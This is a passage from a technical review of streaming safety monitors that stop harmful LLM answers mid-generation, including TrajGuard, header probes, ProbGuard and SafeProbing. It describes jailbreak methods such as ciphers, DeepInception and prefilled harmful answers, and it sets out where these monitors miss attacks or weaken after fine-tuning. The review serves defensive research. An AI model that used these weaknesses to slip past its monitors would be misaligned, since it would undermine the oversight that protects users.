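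TrajGuard uses a monitor to score every token and calls a judge when the scores stay high. To prepare the monitor, Liu and colleagues ran 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions through the model, collected the hidden states of the instructions' tokens, and compressed each state to 64 numbers. For each layer, they computed the average and spread of the harmless states (B) and of the malicious ones (M). They left harmful answers out of this step because models refuse many malicious requests, so these answers are often missing or cut short.

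During generation, the monitor averages the states of the last three tokens, compresses the result to a vector z, and measures its distance to each region:

d_C = √( (z − μ_C)ᵀ Σ_C⁻¹ (z − μ_C) ), for C = B or M,

where μ_C is the centre of the region and Σ_C describes its spread. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a given gap as larger in directions where the region is narrow. The raw risk score for one layer is r = d_B − d_M. It is positive when the state lies closer to the malicious region than to the harmless one.

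The monitor uses eight layers. To choose them, Liu and colleagues took a separate set of jailbreaks and measured how far they had to push each state in a random direction before it left the malicious region. They kept the eight layers with the smallest median distance, reasoning that these are the most sensitive. But this rule could favour layers in which jailbreaks don't look malicious at all, because a state already outside the malicious region gets a distance of zero. The published ablations don't compare these layers with any others. *ADTGuard* (2026) selects layers separately for each prefix instead of using a fixed set.

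Raw scores jump around from token to token, so the monitor smooths them three times. Within each layer, it averages the last eight scores after discarding the extremes. It then averages across the eight layers to get r̄ₜ, and finally updates a running score:

pₜ = 0.2 · r̄ₜ + 0.8 · pₜ₋₁, with p₀ = 0.

TrajGuard raises an alarm when pₜ reaches the threshold γ at three consecutive tokens. Generation then pauses while a judge checks the prompt and the partial answer and outputs one word, safe or unsafe. In the main experiments, the judge is the protected model itself, given a special instruction. If the verdict is unsafe, the answer stops. If it is safe, generation continues, and TrajGuard resets the running score and the count of consecutive tokens to zero so that earlier drift doesn't keep triggering alarms.

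Smoothing delays detection. Suppose the threshold γ is 1, and the cinema chatbot's raw score in every layer is 0 for the 60 harmless tokens and 2 from token 61, where the ending begins. With a plain average over the eight-token window, the running score is 0.05 at token 61, 0.58 at token 65 and 0.96 at token 67. It passes the threshold at token 68, and token 70 is the third in a row above it. The detection delay is nine tokens, even though the raw score was twice the threshold from the first token of the ending.

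Liu and colleagues tested twelve kinds of attack on four models, using 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average ASR and includes Qwen3Guard, the strongest competing defence on average, for comparison.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

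On Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, the average ASR with TrajGuard was 5%. Most of TrajGuard's advantage over Qwen3Guard comes from attacks that disguise the request. On Vicuna, DeepInception had an ASR of 33% with Qwen3Guard and 16% with TrajGuard, and requests in cipher had an ASR of 25% with Qwen3Guard and 13% with TrajGuard. But Liu and colleagues let Qwen3Guard read only the prompt, although versions of it can also read answers. The comparison therefore shows the value of waiting for the answer at least as much as the value of hidden states.

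The average depth at which TrajGuard stopped an attack was between 18 and 33 tokens for seven of the twelve attacks. It was 45 for AutoDAN, 48 for an attack that works up to its goal over several turns, 55 for ciphers, 65 for ReNeLLM and 86 for DeepInception. An alarm at token 86 comes about two thirds of the way through an answer, since answers were capped at around 128 tokens. These depths are measured from the start of the answer, not from the onset of harm, so a late alarm could mean that DeepInception's fiction turns harmful late or that the monitor is slow to detect the harm. The ASR doesn't help distinguish the two, because it counts only answers that GPT-4o gave the worst possible harm rating, and an answer that stops after a few dozen partly harmful tokens may well avoid that rating.

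### What the monitor and the judge each contribute

TrajGuard called the judge 0.06 times per request on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and 0.47 times per request on XSTest. Liu and colleagues had set γ at the 99.5th percentile of scores from harmless answers, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 0.5%, but the rate of calls on Alpaca was twelve times that. This is probably partly because small chances of error at each token add up.

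The judge removes most of these false alarms. Liu and colleagues removed each part in turn on Vicuna and measured the average time added per answer and the increase in false alarms on the two harmless sets.

| Version | Increase in false alarms | Time added per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 18.4 points | 0.8 ms |
| Judge alone, every 40 tokens | 1.0 point | 750.2 ms |
| Both | 1.0 point | 189.9 ms |

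The monitor saves about three quarters of the judge's running time, while the low false alarm rate comes entirely from the judge. The comparison omits the most useful number, the ASR of the judge alone. A judge that reads the text every 40 tokens might stop nearly as many attacks without the monitor, in which case the hidden states would mainly save computation.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard that they had trained on ciphers and DeepInception. On Vicuna, the ASR of DeepInception fell from 16% to zero and that of ciphers from 13% to 7%. The monitor was unchanged, so it must have flagged many of these attacks in the main experiment too, but the original judge classified the answers as safe.

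TrajGuard's published false alarm figure of 1.5% on XSTest is an increase over the rate for Vicuna with no defence. Vicuna alone already refuses 37.0% of the test's harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the total with TrajGuard is about 38.5%. TrajGuard's increase is still much smaller than the 12.4 points added by Qwen3Guard or the 8.4 points added by Llama Guard 3, another guard model.

Liu and colleagues also varied the smoothing on Vicuna. By default, three tokens must exceed the threshold. Requiring one lowered the average ASR from 5% to 2%, but false alarms rose by 8.9 points instead of 1.5. Requiring five doubled the ASR to 10% and limited the rise in false alarms to 0.8 points. The judge still had to confirm every alarm, so the extra false alarms were its own errors, which increased because it was called more often. A window of twelve tokens did slightly better than eight, with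 an ASR of 3% and a 1.3-point rise in false alarms, but the team kept eight to react faster.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. An attacker with full access to the model and the monitor might find answers whose states stay near the harmless region. Specialised fields such as medicine or law may need their own reference regions.

### Any-Depth Alignment: inserting the header again

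Zhang and colleagues insert the assistant header again in the middle of an answer and read risk from the hidden state at that token. The model learned in training to either refuse or comply after this header, and the hidden state now also reflects the part of the answer already generated.

The method comes in two versions. In the lookahead version, the program copies the state of the generation at regular intervals, adds the header to the copy, and lets the copy run for up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program shows the refusal to the user and ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original. This version needs no training or access to hidden states, so Zhang and colleagues could apply it to Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface, by adding an extra assistant turn after the harmful text. Without the defence, Claude refused in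 less than 25% of cases after 100 tokens of a prefilled harmful answer. With it, Claude refused in at least 90% of cases at every depth up to 2,500 tokens.

The probe version skips the lookahead. It runs the inserted header through the model once, takes the hidden state of one header token at one layer, and passes it to a logistic regression, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Zhang and colleagues read layer 15 for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B. The exact layer seems to matter little, since accuracy was close to its maximum across a broad band of middle layers. The choice of token matters more, since header tokens worked far better than a neutral one such as a line break. The token that names the assistant's role was often the best.

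To train the probe, they cut 30,000 conversations to 500 answer tokens each and inserted the header every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples. On new conversations from the same sources, the header probe was right more than 99.5% of the time. In their main test of depth, they prefilled part of a harmful answer and checked whether each defence refused to continue. After 500 harmful tokens, unprotected Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four benchmarks. A version trained with Qi and colleagues' method to break off harmful answers midway refused 47% to 61% of the time, the lookahead 79% to 94%, and the probe at least 99.7%. Across the models tested, the probe's refusal rate stayed near 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens.

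In a separate test, attackers used disguised prompts and the model wrote its own answers, with a check every 25 tokens. The table shows the average ASR of four attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, which searches a branching tree of prompts) on 50 requests. Granite Guardian is a guard model from IBM.

| Model | No defence | Lookahead | Header probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
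| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The lookahead is limited by the model's tendency to refuse, which is why it does so badly on Ministral. The probe does well even on Ministral, so that model's hidden states must contain information about harm that has little effect on its output.

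Granite Guardian did better than the probe against these attacks on four of the five models, and on all five in a second benchmark, although Zhang and colleagues describe the probe as matching or beating strong guard models. The probe raised fewer false alarms. On Gemma-2-9B it flagged 0.4% of XSTest requests, compared with 8.6% for Granite Guardian and 6.2% for the lookahead. As with TrajGuard, these figures count only what the defence flags and leave out the model's own refusals. Gemma refused 14% of the same requests without any defence.

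Their ASR has a different flaw from TrajGuard's. An attack counts as blocked if any check fires and as successful otherwise. A harmless answer that triggers no check therefore counts as a successful attack, while an answer that the probe stops only at token 250 counts as blocked, regardless of what the user has already read. With a check every 25 tokens, the user can see the first 24 tokens of a harmful answer before the first check.

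Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, roughly the time the model needs to write one more token. Checking every 25 tokens therefore adds about 4% to the model's work, and checking at every token would double it. A guard model that rereads the whole text takes nearly 500 milliseconds once the answer reaches 10,000 tokens. *AERIC* (2026) calls a monitor "same-pass" if it uses only what the model has already computed in writing the answer. TrajGuard's monitor is same-pass, although its judge isn't. Any-Depth Alignment isn't same-pass, because the header needs a separate pass.

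The probe also mostly survives further training of the model, but it becomes less effective against disguised prompts. After 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction training, the model with the probe still refused more than 99% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With Qi and colleagues' training method, the refusal rate had dropped from 90% to 10% within 50 steps. But after 200 steps of the same instruction training, the ASR of AutoDAN on Gemma-2-9B with the probe rose from 2% to 42%, or to 28% if the header pass used the original weights. An operator who adapts a model should therefore retest the probe and probably retrain it.

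A more basic worry is that a probe could score well by recognising who wrote the training answers. The harmful ones all came from a GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to comply with anything, while the harmless ones came from two public collections. The harmful answers also have a recognisable style, and tend to open by promising an exhaustive, highly detailed guide. The prefill test can't rule this problem out, because its harmful text came from the same kind of jailbroken model. The tests with disguised prompts are better evidence that the probes detect more than the writer's style, since each model wrote its own answers. The low rate of false alarms on the models' own harmless answers also supports this.

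### Generated tokens or an inserted header?

Both groups conclude that a defence should check for risk again after the prompt, but they disagree about which token to read. TrajGuard relies on generated tokens becoming a more reliable sign of risk as the answer grows. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the last generated token becomes less reliable, and only the inserted header becomes more reliable. If that holds generally, a monitor like TrajGuard is reading the wrong token.

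The two experiments differ in almost every other respect as well.

| | TrajGuard | Last-token probe in Any-Depth Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Eight, averaged | One at a time |
| Tokens behind one reading | At least ten, plus a running average | One |
| Answers under test | The protected model's own, under attack | Text by other models |
| Reference data | Harmless and malicious instructions | Harmless and harmful answers |
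| Measure of separation | Average score against a threshold | Accuracy of a linear classifier |

The choice of layer probably isn't the explanation. TrajGuard's published plots show layers 24 to 27, which are late, whereas Any-Depth Alignment reads layer 15 on the two Llama models that both groups tested. But Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of token at every layer, and the header did better at each one.

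Averaging is a stronger candidate. The state of a single generated token depends heavily on which word comes next, and that may be a comma or "the" in harmful and harmless answers alike. Suppose single-token scores are normally distributed, and the harmful and harmless averages are only half a standard deviation apart. A single reading then has an AUC of 0.64, which is barely useful. Averaging eight independent readings keeps the same gap between the groups but reduces the noise, which raises the AUC to 0.84. The gain would be smaller in practice because neighbouring tokens resemble each other, but averaging can still separate the two groups well when single tokens do not.

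Some evidence supports this. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probe scores along the text and found that the maximum and average over tokens were stable, while the last token's score was not. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) lists several methods already used to combine token scores, including plain averages, sliding windows and learned weights. Some versions of *PGuard* carry a running state from token to token for the same purpose. An inserted header may do this inside the model, because its hidden state can draw on every earlier token of the answer. But that can't be all the header does, because a line break in the same place could draw on the same text and worked much less well.

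The data could also explain part of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues fed each model text it had not written, and a well-trained model would rarely write the harmful text itself. Its generated-token states may differ when it writes its own harmful answer. TrajGuard also has a weakness, because its reference regions come from prompts, and nobody has shown that the malicious region of prompts is the best reference for judging answers.

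These results also conflict less than they seem to. TrajGuard's curves are averages over many attacks, and an average can drift clearly even when individual answers overlap. The monitor alone added 18.4 points of false alarms on harmless requests, so it did not separate harmful from harmless cleanly. Part of the case against generated tokens rests on two-dimensional maps of the hidden states, and reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a boundary that a classifier would find. The header probe is more accurate, but a generated-token probe can still be useful. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) took a set of prefixes that were still safe, sampled eight continuations from each, and found that prefixes with higher scores from generated-token states had more unsafe continuations, so these states evidently carry some information about risk before any harm appears.

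A fair test would use one model's own answers, including harmful ones produced under attack, with the onset of harm marked, and harmless ones to similar-looking prompts. At every depth, it would train the same type of classifier separately on each of four readings from the same layers: the last generated token, an average over roughly the last eight tokens, an inserted header, and an inserted line break. It would set the thresholds so that every classifier flags the same share of harmless answers, then compare how many attacks each catches and with how much delay. Testing on a different model's answers would show whether any classifier had learned to recognise a particular model's writing.

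If the average over generated tokens were as accurate as the header, noise would explain the disagreement, and the same-pass monitor would be the better choice because it can check every token with almost no extra compute. If the header were still clearly more accurate, the extra pass would be worth running, at least every few dozen tokens. The test should also give both methods the same amount of compute, because a header probe that runs every 25 tokens can be more accurate at each check and still raise the alarm later than a noisier monitor that checks every token.

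## Forecasting the rest of an answer from its first tokens

Recognition, which means deciding whether the text so far is unsafe, can come too late even when it is perfect, because it detects harmful text only after the model has written it. Forecasting means estimating how likely the finished answer is to be unsafe, so a trigger based on a forecast can intervene before the model writes anything harmful.

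At token 40 of the cinema example, the chatbot is still describing the setting, and recognition correctly rates the text as safe. If 70 of 100 possible continuations would reveal the ending, the forecast at that point should be 0.7. By token 75, the chatbot has revealed part of the ending, and both methods should flag the text.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Predict, Don't React* and train a guard model, StreamGuard, to forecast. Lenin and colleagues train theirs to recognize harm, so its score is the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. Some systems fall in between. The guard in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) learns to predict from each prefix whether the full answer is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also starts from labels for whole exchanges, but its training lets a probe rate a prefix as harmless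 until the harm appears.

So far, forecasting has shown only a small advantage over recognition. Kavumba and colleagues tested guard models on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the unsafe sentence. StreamGuard's 8B version raised an alarm by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, which was trained for recognition. Their false alarm rates on harmless answers to XSTest were 4.5% and 4.6%. The two guards also differ in base model and training data, so forecasting may not explain the gap. The test counts an alarm at the first token the same as one in the middle of the unsafe sentence, so it doesn't measure how much earlier forecasting raises an alarm.

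### How ProbGuard learns to forecast

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, forecast from the first few tokens of an answer. They define the risk after k tokens as

C_k = P( J(R) = 1 | x, S_k ),

where x is the prompt, S_k is the state of generation after k tokens, R is the finished answer, and J is a judge that outputs 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one.

Nobody can calculate C_k exactly, because the number of possible continuations is astronomical, but sampling gives an estimate. The protected model writes 16 separate continuations of the same prefix, each up to 512 tokens long, at a temperature of 1.0, which means that it samples from its unaltered probabilities. A judge model called CalibEval labels each finished answer, and the estimate C̃_k is the unsafe share:

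C̃_k = (1/16) · [ J(R₁) + … + J(R₁₆) ].

Generating 16 continuations for every check would be too slow in a live system, so Huang and colleagues do it only to prepare the training data. ProbGuard then learns to predict the share in a single pass. Its largest version takes about 36 milliseconds per check.

ProbGuard takes as input the prompt and the probabilities behind each token. At every step, it converts the 50 most probable tokens to text and looks up its own base model's vector for each one. It then averages the 50 vectors, weighted by probability, to get one vector per step. This works across models with different vocabularies and needs no hidden states, but the protected model must expose its token probabilities.

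The probabilities can show that the model was more likely to refuse even when the sampled token begins a compliant answer. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and "Sure" is sampled. A monitor that reads only the text gets "Sure", while ProbGuard gets a mixture in which refusal was more likely. But the mixture doesn't record which token was sampled, so ProbGuard can infer this only from the probabilities at the next step.

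Training adjusts ProbGuard's prediction Ĉ to match the sampled share by minimising

−[ C̃ · log Ĉ + (1 − C̃) · log(1 − Ĉ) ],

which is smallest when Ĉ equals C̃. The training data came from 3,000 harmful prompts, with prefixes of 5 to 15 tokens.

The sampled targets seem to matter more than the input probabilities. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that takes tokens as input instead of probabilities, and its average squared error was only slightly larger on Qwen3-8B (0.0159 instead of 0.0141) and Gemma-2-9B (0.0055 instead of 0.0043). The gap was wider on Llama-3-8B (0.0286 instead of 0.0227).

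### From a forecast to a decision

Suppose the cinema chatbot has written ten tokens about the cast, and 5 of 16 sampled continuations give away the ending. The estimated risk is 5/16, or about 0.31.

One operator runs the chatbot for a film premiere and considers a leaked ending four times as bad as an interrupted review. Its chatbot should stop when 4C > 1 − C, or when the risk C is above 0.2. Another operator runs the chatbot for a film archive and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so its threshold is 0.5. If the risk is 0.31, the premiere chatbot stops and the archive chatbot continues. Over 16 such answers, the premiere operator would prevent about 5 leaks and interrupt about 11 harmless reviews.

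This calculation treats token 10 as the last chance to stop. If the operator can check again, waiting is cheap as long as the ending is still some way off. An exact forecast also has the property that the current risk equals the average risk after the next token:

C_k = E[ C_{k+1} | x, S_k ].

The average forecast therefore stays the same as the model writes, but the forecast for each answer moves towards 0 or 1. By token 60 it may be close to 1 in many of the answers that are about to leak the ending and close to 0 in most of the others. By waiting until then, the archive operator could stop many of the leaks with far fewer interruptions than a threshold of 0.2 at token 10 would cause.

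An estimate from 16 samples is also noisy. If the true risk is 5/16, 16 new continuations will include three or fewer leaks about 21% of the time, putting the estimate below the premiere operator's threshold. Huang and colleagues measured this noise on Qwen3-8B at ten tokens by comparing estimates from 16 continuations with estimates from 128. The safe-or-unsafe decision flipped for 3.6% of prefixes with 16 continuations, 5.6% with 8 and 0.8% with 64. The low rate at 16 suggests that most prefixes in the test had risks well away from the threshold. These rates reflect noise in the training targets only and don't include ProbGuard's own prediction errors.

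### How accurate the forecasts are

A forecast is well calibrated if events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. Huang and colleagues use two measures, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the sampled share. If the prediction for a prefix is 0.40 and the share is 0.31, the squared difference is about 0.008. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), they sort the predictions into ten equal ranges, compare the average prediction with the average share in each, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each range. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a range, so ECE can be low even when individual forecasts are inaccurate.

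| Size of ProbGuard | Brier, 5 tokens | Brier, 20 tokens | ECE, 5 tokens | ECE, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.0174 | 0.0157 | 0.0227 | 0.0140 |
| 4B | 0.0195 | 0.0167 | 0.0300 | 0.0146 |
| 0.6B | 0.0241 | 0.0232 | 0.0412 | 0.0383 |

The square root of the Brier score gives a typical error, which is about 13 percentage points for the 8B version at both lengths. The result at 20 tokens is a mild test of generalisation, since training stopped at 15 tokens.

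Reading fifteen more tokens helped surprisingly little. ProbGuard also reads the prompt, and refusals come early, so five tokens are probably enough to classify most of these cases. The test therefore provides little evidence about answers that start harmlessly and turn harmful hundreds of tokens later.

These Brier scores are lower than they would be under the usual definition because ProbGuard compares the forecast with the sampled share, so a perfect forecast would score close to zero. The standard version, which *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses, compares the forecast with the actual outcome, 0 or 1, so even a perfect forecast of 5/16 would have an expected score of 0.21.

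Averaged over three protected models and three sets of prompts, ProbGuard's Brier score at ten tokens was 0.029, compared with 0.142 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best of 13 alternatives. Most of the alternatives are recognition guards, which judge the request or the text written so far. A guard that correctly rates a harmless opening as safe scores badly here if most of the continuations are unsafe. The comparison therefore shows that recognition scores make poor forecasts, but not that these guards are bad at recognition. Huang and colleagues also report that stopping at ten tokens cut the average success rate of six jailbreak attacks to below 1%. None of their main tests measures how often false alarms occur on ordinary requests, which an operator would need to know before choosing a threshold.

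### What a forecast takes for granted

C_k is specific to one model, one set of sampling settings, and one judge. If any of these changes, the correct forecast changes, even for the same prompt and prefix.

StreamGuard's performance depends partly on which model writes the continuations used to train it. Kavumba and colleagues normally use 16 continuations per prefix, four from each of four models. When they used only Llama-3-8B, StreamGuard fired by the end of the unsafe sentence in 93.8% of cases. With only Qwen2.5-7B, this fell to 85.9%, and StreamGuard missed 7.8% of the unsafe answers, up from 4.6%. Qwen may have completed more of the prefixes safely, which would lower the training targets. A forecast trained on a cautious model would then underestimate the risk from a more compliant one.

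The probability of harm depends on the sampling settings. Under greedy decoding, each prefix has only one continuation, so the true risk is either 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.31 from a predictor trained at temperature 1.0 may still be useful for ranking prefixes, but it is no longer the probability of harm. The forecast also excludes harm that appears after the 512-token cap. According to the *ProbGuard* model card, results depend on the protected model, its tokenizer, the decoding strategy, the prefix length and the threshold. The card recommends choosing the threshold on validation data and also checking the finished response in high-risk applications.

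Judges can disagree enough to reverse a decision about whether to stop an answer. On one set of answers with existing safety labels, CalibEval flagged 94.4% of the unsafe answers and 5.8% of the safe ones, while GPT-5 flagged 99.6% of the unsafe answers and 41.4% of the safe ones. If 5 of 16 continuations were truly unsafe and both judges made errors at these rates, the expected risk would be about 0.33 under CalibEval and 0.60 under GPT-5. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would let the answer continue under CalibEval but stop it under GPT-5. Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on CalibEval's labels but measured attack success with GPT-5, so their test used a different definition of harm from the one ProbGuard learned to forecast.

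### Forecasting before the first token: Prefix Probing

A model's probabilities also contain information about its answer before it has written anything. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, compare how readily a model would open with a refusal and how readily it would open by cooperating. (The "prefixes" in the name are these trial openings, which the user never sees.) For each opening, the method averages the log-probabilities of its tokens. It then averages over five refusals and five cooperative openings, and subtracts:

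s(x) = ℓ_refuse(x) − ℓ_agree(x).

The method classifies the prompt as harmful if s(x) exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose there is one opening of each kind. The two tokens of "I can't" have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, and those of "Sure, here" (ignoring the comma) have 0.1 and 0.5. The average log-probabilities are −0.86 and −1.50. The score is the first minus the second, or 0.64, which leans towards refusal.

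The model's processing of the prompt is cached, so only the short openings need extra computation. A check took 3 to 15 milliseconds on eight models. The average F1 on five sets of prompts ranged from 78.6 to 86.1, and the best result was slightly higher than the 85.6 of the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B.

The openings have to suit the model. Yang and colleagues searched for them using 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, keeping the token sequences whose probability differed most between the two groups. On Qwen3-8B, handwritten openings had an AUC of 0.299, worse than chance, while those found by the search reached 0.840. Some of the openings it found are fragments that no person would write. Openings also transferred poorly between models that reason before answering and ordinary chat models.

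A high score means the finished answer is likely to be safe, because the score is highest when the model is most inclined to refuse. The score can still detect harmful requests, since safety-trained models tend to refuse them. Jailbreaks are a problem because many of them succeed by making a cooperative opening more likely, which also lowers the score. Consistent with this, three of the strongest models for Prefix Probing roughly matched Qwen3Guard-8B on plain harmful instructions, but on the test set that includes jailbreaks they had F1 scores between 80.8 and 82.1, compared with its 89.7.

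A detector of this kind can still catch requests that a model treats as suspicious but answers anyway. Yang and colleagues asked two models whether each prompt in a harmful set was unsafe, and separately had them answer the prompts as usual. In about 5% of cases, the model labelled the prompt unsafe but still wrote a harmful answer.

### Probing in the middle of an answer: SafeProbing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, also test a trial phrase, but they do it during the answer. They noticed that jailbroken models sometimes write a harmful answer and then add a disclaimer. Their method, SafeProbing, copies the prefix, appends "Note that this is", and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". The measure is the loss, the average negative log-probability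 of the tokens in that phrase:

L = −(1/m) · Σᵢ log p(dᵢ | prompt, prefix, "Note that this is", d₁ … dᵢ₋₁),

where d₁ … d_m are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low loss means that the phrase fits. SafeProbing checks a random 20% of the steps and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal if the loss drops below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.14 per token.

The original model writes the answer, and a lightly fine-tuned copy probes it. Zhao and colleagues trained this copy on about 900 examples to make the disclaimer more likely after harmful answers and less likely after harmless ones. The training helps but isn't essential. SafeProbing stopped 93.1% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B with it and 90.3% without it, averaged over three kinds of attack.

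Across seven kinds of jailbreak, SafeProbing raised the share of attack prompts that ended in a safe response from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral-7B. SafeDecoding reached 32.7% and 19.3% in the same tests. SafeProbing wrongly refused 18 of XSTest's 250 harmless requests on Qwen and 11 on Mistral. It was less effective against DRA, an attack that disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it. In a smaller test on three other models, between 61% and 75% of DRA prompts ended in a safe response.

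Zhao and colleagues also compared checking during the answer with checking once at the end. The table shows the share of attack prompts that ended in a safe response. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that builds up a library of strategies.

| Model | Attack | No defence | One check at the end | 5% of steps | 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7% | 28.8% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
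| Qwen2.5-7B | ReNeLLM | 20.4% | 33.1% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DRA | 5.6% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
| Mistral-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 15.2% | 86.9% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Mistral-7B | ReNeLLM | 0.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% | 96.2% |
| Mistral-7B | DRA | 15.6% | 91.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

A published example suggests why the final check does so badly on Qwen. The loss is 4.37 after an introduction that announces a guide to identity theft, drops to 0.16 once the answer lists concrete methods, and climbs to 5.29 after a closing sentence about how organisations can protect themselves. The disclaimer no longer fits after that sentence, even though the harmful text is still in the answer.

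More checks also give the program more chances to fire, which must explain some of the improvement. The extra checks should also raise more false alarms, but the comparison doesn't report over-refusal for each schedule. Checking only 5% of the steps works nearly as well because the harmful passages are usually long. The chance of missing a 20-token passage completely is about 1% when the program checks 20% of the steps and 36% when it checks 5%. With the sparser schedule, the chance of missing a 60-token passage completely falls below 5%. That schedule made answers 12% slower, compared with 48% for the main setting.

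The same example indicates that SafeProbing mostly recognises harm rather than forecasting it. The introduction made it clear where the answer was heading, yet the loss stayed well above the threshold until the harmful details appeared. The phrase "illegal and unethical" also limits which kinds of harm the method can find. The cinema chatbot would need a different phrase, because giving away an ending is neither illegal nor especially unethical. A new phrase would also need a new threshold, because the loss depends on the wording. On jailbroken answers, Zhao and colleagues found a loss of 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" and 2.28 for "against the law".

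### Using a forecast to cancel an alarm

A token-level guard can flag an answer too early when a phrase looks dangerous out of context. For example, "how to overdose" might come from a leaflet on preventing overdoses. *FreoStream* handles such cases with a second step that runs only after the guard flags an answer. This step predicts a summary of the rest of the answer, reasons about the prefix and the summary together, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

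With GPT-4o as the protected model, this step reduced over-refusal from 28.7% to 7.2% on four sets of harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals. The average ASR of four jailbreak attacks hardly changed, from 12.0% without the step to 12.5% with it. The experiment removed the whole step, so the improvement may come from predicting the continuation or just from examining the prefix for longer.

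The second step runs while the model keeps writing, so users don't have to wait when the first alarm is false. When the alarm is correct, though, the model can keep producing unsafe text until the second step finishes, and the user will see that text unless the application holds it back.

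## Training classifiers to find where harm begins

Most streaming guards, including the one FreoStream builds on, classify every token of an answer as it arrives. Training such a classifier requires examples that mark where harm begins, but most safety datasets have only one label per answer.

One way around this is to train a classifier on finished answers and use it on unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference* by training Qwen2.5-7B to classify complete answers, then running it on every prefix. The share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged rose from 6.7% to 36.8%, even though an alarm required ten prefixes to score at least 0.9. The share of harmful answers it caught also rose, from 92.3% to 98.4%. Li and colleagues had expected such a classifier to stop harmful answers late, because it works best on complete text, but nearly all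 of its errors were false alarms. Some of these come from checking each answer hundreds of times instead of once.

Another option is to copy the whole answer's label onto each of its tokens. The harmless opening of a harmful answer then counts as unsafe, and the classifier learns to flag similar openings in harmless answers too. *ADTGuard* includes a version trained this way, which flagged 137 of 467 harmless test answers, compared with 38 for the same system with refined token labels.

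Token labels therefore matter a great deal, but someone has to decide where the harm begins.

### One answer, three onsets

Suppose the cinema chatbot uses its first 40 tokens to warn that giving away an ending spoils a film. It then continues: "However, since you asked, here is how the film ends. The captain opens the letter and learns that her brother sank the ship." If every word and punctuation mark is one token, "However" is token 41, the second sentence starts at token 54, and "sank" is token 64.

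An annotator could defend any of these three as the onset. The warning ends at "However", and an operator who wants to prevent leaks would want to stop the answer there. But the first sentence reveals none of the plot, so a second annotator might choose token 54, where the first sentence that breaks the rule begins. Lenin and colleagues' definition of the onset also supports that choice. A strict annotator might wait for "sank", the first word that reveals the secret.

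The table shows the measured delay for two monitors, which raise their alarms at tokens 45 and 66.

| Onset marked at | Alarm at token 45 | Alarm at token 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 41, "However" | 4 tokens late | 25 tokens late |
| Token 54, start of the revealing sentence | 9 tokens early | 12 tokens late |
| Token 64, "sank" | 19 tokens early | 2 tokens late |

The monitors and the text are the same in every row, but the first monitor is clearly better when the onset is at "However". If the onset is at "sank", the second monitor is almost perfect, and the first interrupts the answer before it becomes harmful. If a guard checked only at the end of each sentence, the choice between tokens 54 and 64 would make no difference, but the choice between tokens 41 and 54 would still matter.

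A benchmark could record the range from 41 to 64 and report the delay measured from each end. The systems below instead choose a single point, each by a different rule.

### FineHarm and the Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues released the Streaming Content Monitor in June 2025, along with FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and answers with a label for every token. They started with 43,628 answers, most from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset, and the rest from a version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety restrictions. They classified each newly generated answer as harmful or not by a vote of three moderation tools.

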